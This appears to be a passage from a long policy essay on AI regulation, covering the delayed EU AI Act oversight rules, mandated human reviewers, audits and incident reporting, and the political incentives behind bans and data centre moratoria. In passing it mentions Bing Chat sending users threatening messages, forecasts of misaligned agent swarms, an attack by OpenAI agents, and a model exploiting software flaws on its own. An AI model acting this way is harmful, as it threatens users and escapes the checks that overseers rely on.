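None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality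 management, by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendments mostly delayed the rules.

The new dates matter less for systems already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that buys screening software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without a trained overseer, and would have a reason to delay redesigning it.

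### A clinician for every refusal

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Unlike Article 14, the law lists what that person must review and consider: the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

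The statute relies on the reviewer's medical licence as evidence of training. A licence ensures years of clinical education, but not knowledge of how the software reached its recommendation or where it tends to fail. California law also limits how long insurers may take, generally to five business days once they have the information and 72 hours in urgent cases. These limits protect patients from long waits, but the law sets no minimum time for reading a file.

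A 2023 ProPublica investigation shows what token compliance could look like. It reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 payment denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged the claims. Cigna disputed the account. On those figures, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a file, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 70 full-time doctors over the two months. Nobody can review and consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so signing at that speed would break SB 1120. However, the state would have to obtain the insurer's records to detect the violation.

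The cost of having doctors review refusals properly may itself help patients. The ban covers denials, delays and changes, which leaves insurers more freedom to automate approvals. Refusing a cheap treatment could then cost more in doctors' time than paying for it. That would reduce wrongful refusals even if doctors were no more accurate than the software, but it would also lead insurers to pay for some treatment that does no good.

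### A driver in the cab

In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from public roads unless a human safety operator was physically present. The bill would also have required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to report to legislators on the technology's effects on public safety and trucking jobs, so its supporters were concerned about employment as well as safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024.

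Physical presence is easy to check at the roadside but is weak evidence of what the person is doing. California's rules for testing self-driving cars at that time were stricter. They required test drivers to complete training, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and then to watch the road and be ready to take control immediately. An ordinary truck licence shows that someone can drive a truck, which is a different skill from watching a machine drive one for hours and noticing immediately when it goes wrong.

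In 2025 the company Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas, and within weeks put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer had asked for it. Aurora said the software remained responsible for all of the driving. An observer like that would preserve a job, and might satisfy a rule that required only a person's presence, without making the truck safer.

### The person who takes the blame

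The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that the human may be there to absorb blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control panel light had led them to believe that an open valve was shut.

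The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern closely. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed the road. The safety operator, who according to police was streaming a television show on a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that it sounded an alert only in the last fifth of a second. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The operator was at fault, but so was Uber, for relying on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

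Written rules can have a similar effect. Under the AI Act, the provider's instructions are supposed to help the human reviewer decide when to intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the system causes harm, it will matter how closely the reviewer followed them. The company that wrote the instructions can then argue that the reviewer was at fault rather than its product. The objection most weakens the argument from accountability, because the reviewer is held responsible for something they could not control. It also suggests that requiring a human reviewer could make systems worse, since a company that can shift the blame has less reason to fix its product.

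Crootof, Kaminski and Price take the danger seriously but do not conclude that lawmakers should abandon human oversight. They want the law to treat the person and the machine as one system, and they look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators have long set rules for operators' training, staffing and equipment. The AI Act goes some way towards this by placing its duties and fines on organisations rather than the individual overseer, but this does not protect the overseer from dismissal or from prosecution under other laws. Stronger rules could cap cases per reviewer, forbid employers from punishing reviewers who overrule the software, and keep companies liable for errors their reviewers approved.

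Those changes would work best where the reviewer has time to think. An insurer can hire enough doctors to read the files if a regulator requires it to. But a truck at motorway speed covers nearly 30 metres a second, so a driver with a fifth of a second's warning cannot prevent a crash, whatever their training. If the machine cannot warn them earlier, making the person in the cab responsible for the crash shifts the blame to them without preventing it.

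## The case for audits, incident reports and provenance rules before restrictions

A pause on AI development stops safe projects along with dangerous ones, and a human oversight mandate slows good decisions as well as bad ones. Some people therefore want governments to gather information first. They would require audits, incident reports and provenance labels now, accept the costs to companies and regulators, and later restrict only what the information shows to be dangerous. New York City's hiring rule takes only the first step, since it requires audits but doesn't require any response to a bad one.

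Putting audits, incident reports and provenance rules before restrictions is a response to what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), acting too early may entrench weak or badly calibrated rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Those who want information first hold that regulators know less than companies, that early rules lock in early mistakes, and that narrow rules keep more of AI's benefits.

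### Why information might come first

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and asked a group of academics how the state should approach the problem. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supports the first premise with the history of industries that hid what they knew. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues find AI companies secretive too, though they do not accuse them of the same motives. They cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores predate the transparency laws in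 California and New York.

More disclosure would not be enough on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety and security details confidential, so independent auditors have to review them in private.

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their example for the second premise. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines online, spread out of control to 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained afterwards because too much already depended on the original design. AI rules can become outdated in the same way. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If nobody updates the threshold, increasingly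 capable models will fall below it.

The internet example also supports the opposite conclusion. The early mistake was leaving security out, and Bommasani and colleagues use it to argue for acting while the design can still change. The second premise therefore supports having rules that are easy to revise more than it supports having no rules yet.

Seat belts illustrate the third premise. American regulators credit them with saving more than 8,900 lives a year, and they don't make cars less useful. Limits on AI models themselves may sacrifice more usefulness and prevent less harm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a group of scholars find many criticisms of such limits compelling, including that they block useful applications while preventing little harm. The scholars would rather act where the harm occurs. They note that the response to Hurricane Katrina centred on a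 $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that worrying about excessive regulation gets the priorities wrong, because the harm it would do is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating dangerous AI too little. This is hard to dispute if the danger is human extinction and its probability is more than tiny. The argument applies much less to a hiring tool, where the possible harm and benefit are of similar size.

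### Leicht's three steps

Anton Leicht makes the most developed political argument for this order in his March 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would have stopped data centre construction. He argues that readers who fear an AI catastrophe should oppose a pause even if they are right about the danger.

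Leicht claims that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Developers already need all the computing power they can get, so there is no idle hardware that would let a new method suddenly leap ahead. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could scare off the investors who sustain these conditions. Development would eventually resume, perhaps in places where governments could not easily see it.

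He then argues that safety advocates do not have the votes to pass a pause themselves, so they would need a broad anti-AI coalition of people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and the power of technology companies. Most of those causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so when the coalition bargained over details, safety advocates would lose the provisions that mattered mainly to them, such as a ban on exporting chips and limits on what companies develop internally.

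Legislators would also drop the international treaty, because they would want a victory before the presidential primaries and a treaty takes much longer to negotiate than a domestic moratorium takes to pass. The United States would then pause alone, while chips, money and talent moved to countries where American voters have no say. A single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development. Leicht thinks a watered-down pause would leave the world less safe than no pause at all, whereas a watered-down climate law still cuts some emissions.

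*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this prediction. It argues that a movement strong enough to pass a measure as drastic as a pause would probably have convinced lawmakers of the danger, and that they would then want the safeguards too. One commenter noted that the data centre bill already banned exports to countries without laws protecting people from AI. Leicht had addressed the ban in his essay, arguing that supply chains would move abroad over time. In response to the broader criticism, he said that safety advocates could be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to shape it.

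No pause has passed Congress, so nobody knows who is right. The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September is some evidence against Leicht, since it targets the danger that safety advocates fear most. But sponsors can put whatever they like in a draft, and Leicht's prediction is about what remains after legislators bargain over it, which they have not yet done with this bill.

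Leicht's alternative has three steps. Governments first require transparency and safety reporting, protect whistleblowers, help companies coordinate, and hire people who can use what they learn. Next they build a closely supervised market in which independent assessors check whether companies keep their promises. Finally they write what he calls "surgical" rules for the problems the assessors find. He leaves their content open because he thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them.

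The second step, independent audits, has begun to enter law. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Independent checks could also restrain companies without further rules. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessments. With such assessments, insurers might charge careless developers more for cover.

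The weak point of the plan is its timing. The Illinois audits start in January 2028, and if Amodei's forecast about swarms of misaligned agents is right, the danger could arrive well before then. The steps are also hard to speed up. A critique written for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, because evaluations, comparable reports and audits all depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated.

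### Why California's advisers want incident reports

Bommasani and colleagues give four reasons for a government system of adverse event reporting, the medical name for incident reporting. The first is that regulators do not have to predict what will go wrong. They can ask for reports of any injury, property damage or financial loss above a certain size, and so learn of causes they had not considered.

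Early reports can also prevent later accidents. A company that has to write up a small failure may fix the cause before it produces a large one, and pooled reports can reveal a flaw that several companies share. Pooling matters more for AI than for many products, because a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others.

Their third reason is coordination. A standard report can quickly reach whoever can act on it, whether another developer or an agency with the right powers. The agency may not need a new law. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, for example, a health regulator might already have the authority to intervene.

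Finally, reporting is less burdensome than other ways of regulating AI. A developer has to file a report only when something has gone wrong, and the government can require more paperwork for serious incidents than for minor ones.

Incident reporting can still be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run a mandatory reporting system. They also acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They suggest making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and starting with a short list of tightly defined harms so that trivial reports do not bury important ones. The short list partly undercuts their first reason for incident reporting, since a regulator who asks only about known harms will hear less about new ones. Regulators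 would have to rely on voluntary reports and regular revisions of the list to fill that gap.

### Waiting for proof

A government that wants evidence before it restricts anything can postpone restrictions indefinitely. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation until long after it was needed. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper et al. also print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation, and invite readers to guess which is which.

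The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but some of the people who make it about AI may still be right. Tobacco companies were hiding strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas much of the evidence for some of the worst dangers from AI does not exist yet.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began sending users threatening messages in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they catch openly hateful output more readily than subtler bias. Many also depend on funding from the companies that regulation would affect.

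Some harms give no usable warning at all. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes prove very little. If every launch had carried a 28% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe launches in a row would still have been

*0.72⁹ ≈ 5%*

Some AI incidents since Casper and colleagues wrote have served as warnings, including the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, but the next failure could be much worse than the last.

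Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food companies. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from a rule that produces knowledge. Governments can therefore pass process rules now, without first agreeing on which dangers are real.

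Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would register frontier models, commission independent risk assessments, report incidents and document how they would shut a model down. The list also includes provenance labels, which Leicht's plan leaves out. With labels, investigators could see how much fraud uses AI-made voices, for example, and judge whether limits on voice cloning would help. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the measures fully in place in the European Union and only one in the United States, a national AI safety institute.

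Much of the list is paperwork, and Casper and colleagues explain why it has to be compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could later use the document in court. A voluntary system therefore rewards companies for not looking closely at those dangers. If every developer must keep records, courts and regulators can compare them and identify the careless developers. Casper and colleagues also address the complaint that such records might lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence is meant to inform lawmakers' decisions.

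Reporting rules deal well with deliberate delay, but less well with harms that come without warning. The Shuttle program had safety warnings that went unheeded, and a duty to show them to outsiders might have helped. But if a danger leaves no trace in a company's tests or records, no reporting rule will uncover it in time.

### Where a pause remains possible

None of these writers say governments must wait for people to die before pausing AI. Casper and colleagues call a lack of evidence a legitimate argument for postponing restrictions but "not necessarily decisive", so high enough stakes could outweigh it. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, tests and scientific reasoning as evidence, arguing that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They want governments to be able to act early and decisively when such evidence supports it.

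*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if audits find that a system is too dangerous to build, and calls the idea of maybe pausing later incoherent. That position would be coherent if a government said beforehand which findings would justify a stop and could enforce one. Leicht's March essay neither specifies those findings nor provides a way to enforce a stop.

By November, Leicht had moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he still calls a pause a blunder but wants governments to prepare three ways of slowing AI: limits on the computing power used for development, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and caps on how much progress they may make in a given time. He expects the speed of progress to frighten politicians soon. If nobody has prepared a better option by then, he thinks they will shut down a lab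 or two or ban new models.

This goes further than his original third step, because the speed of AI development could justify slowing it even if no audit had found a specific danger. The safety standards could also amount to a pause for any developer that failed to meet them. Leicht admits that most ways of pacing AI are almost unworkable today. For example, to enforce a safety standard, a government needs assessors who can tell whether a developer has met it, and the market for such assessors is only beginning to form.

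## How short-term political incentives could favour blunt restrictions

Leicht predicts that frightened politicians will shut down a lab or ban new models. He assumes that officials respond more to fear and the next election than to costs and benefits. Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about how far that is true. Most of their theories predate modern AI and come from studying floods, trucks and toxic waste, but they suggest several reasons why an official might choose a ban when an audit would do more good.

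### Blame, and the harm voters can see

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to real or feared losses than to gains. An official who allows an AI hiring tool can therefore expect much more anger from the applicants it treats unfairly than thanks from those it helps.

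Weaver describes several ways politicians avoid blame, and not all of them lead to bans. Politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join the winning side. They also give up discretion, even when using it could earn them credit. A ban suits an official who wants less discretion, because nobody then has to approve a particular system and answer for it later. A human oversight mandate provides a scapegoat in advance, namely the overseer. But an audit rule also lets an official pass the decision to an auditor. Blame avoidance therefore better explains why officials dislike approving systems one by one than why they would prefer a ban to an audit.

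Voters also seem to reward disaster relief but not disaster preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across US counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending won the president's party roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training, won it no votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage.

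Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief spending over the previous three years, so the data do not support the explanation that voters have short memories. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but spending on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Healy and Malhotra could not fully explain why voters do not reward preparedness. One possibility they raise is that nobody can observe the damage that preparedness prevented.

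AI audits and bans adopted before anything has gone wrong both resemble levees in this respect, so the finding is poor evidence that officials will rush to ban AI early. It fits better with officials neglecting a risk and then acting conspicuously after an accident. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the September 11 attacks may have received too much attention for this reason. Public concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the drop.

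### How a fear spreads

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this shortcut can turn one striking event into pressure for a new law. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient fatal advice and the story is widely reported. People who know little about chatbots see that others are alarmed and reasonably conclude that the danger is real. Some who doubt it keep quiet, or join in, because they don't want to seem callous. As people talk more about the danger, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely. By the time legislators take an interest, they may hear almost no disagreement.

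Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off such a process "availability entrepreneurs". Environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter regulation, and companies publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein credit some campaigns with overcoming public apathy about long-neglected problems, and they count the American civil rights struggle among the movements that spread this way. An alarm that spreads through publicity may therefore be justified. To catch unjustified alarms, they propose more peer review and cost-benefit analysis within government, better protection for civil servants from sudden public demands, and a public database of scientific information about risks.

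Fear can also make people insensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to face a painful but harmless electric shock whether the shock had a 1% chance of happening or was certain. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure make the same mistake. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 1% or 10%, and frightened voters might demand the same law in either case, though two experiments about arsenic and electric shocks are weak evidence for that.

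### Who gains from the rule

Restrictions can also come from people who are not frightened. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He reasoned that a government can protect established firms by keeping competitors out, whereas a cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines from 1938, had not allowed any new major airline to start by the time Stigler wrote. Each passenger lost too little from this to organise against it.

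Stigler tested the theory on the limits that US states set on the size and weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, and railways had an interest in strict ones because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. States did set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, for which trucks were not yet serious competition. But states with better roads also had looser limits, as one would expect if legislators only wanted to protect the roads. Together, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The clearest evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a difference that concern for the roads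 can't easily explain.

A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that even rules that improve health or safety can favour large firms, which can better afford to comply. Examples include drug testing rules and the banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many small banks to close.

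In AI, the established interests could be either the leading developers or the occupations that AI competes with. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries more about the occupations, and notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. That point has weakened since April 2025, when Ball made it. By late 2026, Amodei had proposed a federal law for frontier developers and OpenAI a federal framework. Both may well be sincere about the danger, but leading developers would still find the costs easier to bear than smaller rivals would.

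Ball lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups whose income AI threatens. If one central agency regulated frontier AI, they would all know where to lobby. Ball calls such an agency a "legal chokepoint" that these groups could use to slow AI development or make AI products less useful. For example, they could press for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work, as a Nevada Senate bill, SB 199, proposed. The reviewers would collect a fee for work the software had already done. Ball accepts that these groups have every right to lobby, but wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

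The Nevada example doesn't quite support Ball's argument, because SB 199 was a bill in a state legislature and needed no central AI regulator. California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care also came from a legislature. Professions can evidently seek mandatory review from any lawmaking body. A central agency with authority only over catastrophic risks could not grant it, so the breadth of an agency's powers matters more than whether it is central. Mandatory review may also be good policy, even if the reviewers profit from it.

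As an alternative, Ball proposes several private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. Developers who chose to join one and met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Lobbyists would have to win over several bodies instead of one. Developers could shop around for the most lenient body, but Ball includes safeguards against this.

Commercial interests rarely win protection by asking for it openly. In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how they find more respectable allies. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story behind Yandle's theory. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had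 to meet. The bootleggers' money might not have been enough to get the law passed, but the Baptists gave legislators a moral reason to vote for it.

Yandle thought labour, as well as industry, could play the bootlegger. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), he wrote that both look to regulators to protect them from competitors, new technology and anything else that threatens profits or jobs. A union that wants a driver in every autonomous truck fits that description, and road safety campaigners could play the Baptists. By 1999 Yandle was arguing that social regulation lasts only when both bootleggers and Baptists demand it, according to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

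An alliance of this kind is a reason to look closely at the details of a restriction, because people with money at stake will care most about those. A legislator who only wants safer roads might accept remote monitoring or better sensors, but neither would keep a driver employed. The alliance is not evidence that the restriction is bad, since the campaigners may be right about the trucks regardless of who else benefits.

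### One official, three choices

To see how these incentives could combine, suppose that a use of AI brings a country $100 million a year in benefits, spread thinly over many people, and causes $20 million a year in expected harm. An audit would cost $5 million a year and halve the harm, but only after the next election. A ban would remove both the benefits and the harm.

Once the audit takes full effect, it is the best choice for society, leaving 100 − 5 − 10 = 85, compared with 80 under no rule and 0 under a ban. But suppose the official in charge wants to be re-elected. The official counts benefits and costs at a tenth of their value, because they are spread so thinly that people barely notice them. Any harm before the election counts five times over, because it will be in the news. The audit can't reduce that harm in time, so the full 20 counts against it. The table gives the scores in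 millions of dollars a year.

| | No rule | Audit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, with the audit in full effect | 80 | 85 | 0 |
| Official, if the harm comes before the election | −90 | −90.5 | 0 |
| Official, if the harm comes after the election | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the second row, the official picks the ban, which is the worst choice for society. This happens more because almost nobody speaks up for the benefits than because of fear. An official who counted the harm at its true value would still score "no rule" at 10 − 20 = −10 and choose the ban. So would any official who counted the harm at more than half its true value.

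A faster audit would not change the result. If it halved the harm immediately, it would score 10 − 0.5 − 50 = −40.5, still far below the ban. But if users would protest so loudly that the official counted every dollar of benefit and cost, the fast audit would score 100 − 5 − 50 = 45, while no rule and a ban would both score 0. The example therefore does not fit a popular chatbot, whose users would notice a ban at once. It also leaves out leakage, which would leave some of the harm in place after a ban.

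### The same incentives in favour of speed

If the harm comes after the election, the official in the example ignores it. Having no rule then scores 10, the audit 9.5 and the ban 0, so the official does nothing, although an audit would be better for society. The official's choice changes only because the harm comes later. The official rejects the audit in both cases because its drawbacks are immediate and its benefit comes too late to matter to the official.

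Many observers think governments are in this position with AI and restrict it too little. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, finds that every major power has favoured innovation over safety, and traces this to fear of foreign rivals. A government that feels threatened pays for chips, data centres and domestic AI models. Its rivals see its capabilities grow, feel threatened in turn, and do the same. Insecure governments also avoid binding international commitments, so the agreements they reach are too weak to reassure anyone and the insecurity continues.

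In Reddy's account, public pressure slows this race, because visible harm leads people to demand oversight. But the pressure takes effect late, since harms take time to appear, and companies have more money to lobby against regulation as investment grows. Capable models also spread to thousands of organisations, which makes it harder for regulators to know whom to target. Better monitoring would help governments respond faster, and a dramatic event can also shorten the delay. Reddy's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws on its own led governments to consider oversight before release.

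Carvão and colleagues describe a similar pressure on opinion in the United States. Politicians present AI as a race that only one country can win, and investment in AI adds to short-term economic growth, so anyone who urges caution can seem foolish or unpatriotic. Unlike the social pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe, this pressure silences people who are worried about AI rather than people who are not.

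Lobbying by AI companies would also change the official's choice in the example. Suppose that $30 million of the $100 million in benefits goes to a few companies, whose lobbying leads the official to count their share in full. The benefits now score 30 + 7 = 37 instead of 10. The official would choose a ban only if they counted the harm at more than 1.85 times its true value, compared with 0.5 times before. On these figures, lobbying can prevent a ban when concern about harm is moderate, but not when a scandal just before an election leads the official to count the harm at five times its true value.

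Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments will restrict some uses of AI too much and others too little. In his view, they care little about harms that fall abroad or after the next election, but a great deal about military rivals and small, well-organised groups at home. He therefore expects them to protect copyright holders and drivers' unions from AI while racing to put it into weapons. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where strict regulation held back civilian power stations but governments still built enough bombs to threaten civilisation.

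Tabarrok also doubts that advocates of AI safety can control the results of their success. When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. The National Environmental Policy Act, which American environmentalists won around 1970, now obstructs the shift to clean energy. According to Tabarrok, it exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms.

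Readers who fear an AI catastrophe replied that they knew regulation often fails, but want to try it because they think leaving developers unregulated is more dangerous. One commenter also asked how leaving companies alone would stop governments from developing AI themselves, and Tabarrok's nuclear comparison does not show how. If governments will build military AI anyway, restricting companies still removes one source of danger, though it also means losing civilian benefits. His argument is stronger against broad powers for regulators, which other groups can redirect, than against a narrow rule on the most dangerous training runs.

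### How to tell the explanations apart

Officials may also restrict AI because the risk warrants it. Carvão and colleagues list the usual public reasons for regulating a market, including harm to third parties, buyers who know less than sellers, and risks to a whole system. The view that regulation serves the public was one of the two main views Stigler argued against. A single ban can fit almost any of these explanations, so testing them fairly requires looking at when restrictions appear, what they cover and what happens to them afterwards.

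| Explanation | When restrictions appear | What they cover | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials fear blame | After a widely reported incident, even if the risk is small | Vivid harms | They outlast the scare, because lifting them is risky |
| Incumbents want protection | When AI starts to compete with an organised group | That group's work, or costs that small rivals cannot bear | The group defends them even if AI proves safe |
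| Governments favour speed | Late, or not at all | Little that investors or armed forces care about | Companies win delays and exemptions |
| Officials serve the public interest | When evidence of risk grows, with or without publicity | The riskiest uses, including the government's own | They tighten or loosen with the evidence |

A serious near miss that regulators hear about but journalists do not would help show whether officials act in the public interest or mainly to avoid blame. Officials who serve the public interest should respond to it, while those who mainly fear blame can safely ignore it. A major accident would reveal less, because it makes headlines and also gives officials information about the risk, so both kinds of officials would have reason to respond. Researchers could find such near misses in mandatory incident reports, provided they could later see the confidential ones.

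Researchers could look for incumbents' influence by comparing occupations in which AI makes equally serious mistakes equally often. If only well-organised occupations get mandatory human review, safety is unlikely to be the whole reason. Researchers could also compare the rules for AI with those for people doing the same work. If legislators require a second opinion on every diagnosis by software, but not on diagnoses by doctors who make more mistakes, they are probably not comparing the risks.

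How supporters handle a moratorium with a fixed end date can also indicate why they wanted it. If they wanted time to learn, they can be expected to fund research while it lasts and say beforehand what results would let them end it. Officials who only want to avoid blame have little reason to do either, and can extend the moratorium when it expires.

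## What the record of adoption shows about governments' motives

Governments' motives are easier to infer from hundreds of similar decisions than from a single ban. The largest such group is the pauses on building data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. American towns and counties have rushed to adopt these pauses, mostly since 2025. The pauses affect AI only indirectly, but researchers have studied them systematically, so they are the best available test of the explanations above.

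### Data centres

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties up to October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. The totals are approximate because 234 of the records still need checking. In 256 of the counties, no data centre project was on record, which might suggest that officials were reacting to a fear that had spread from elsewhere. Local projects mattered too, since about 27% of counties with a recorded project adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one. A county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months after a developer announced a project, but only 0.38 points higher in the following six months.

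Officials with no project to consider generally described their pauses as precautionary. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that they wanted time to write standards before anyone signed a contract. Writing the standards first makes sense because a permit usually gives a developer rights that later rules cannot easily remove. These pauses don't fit the idea that officials ignore a danger until something goes wrong. However, officials give up little by pausing when no developer is waiting to build, so these pauses are weak evidence of how much they care.

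Miklian found that counties where the local press covered a data centre project adopted restrictions at almost the same rate as counties without such coverage. Of 82 counties with coverage, 11 adopted a restriction in the five months after the month of the announcement, as did 10 of 82 without it. This suggests that publicity did not drive restrictions, but the numbers are small, and residents also learn about data centres from social media and national news. Restrictions seemed to spread between counties where the same opposition groups were active, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

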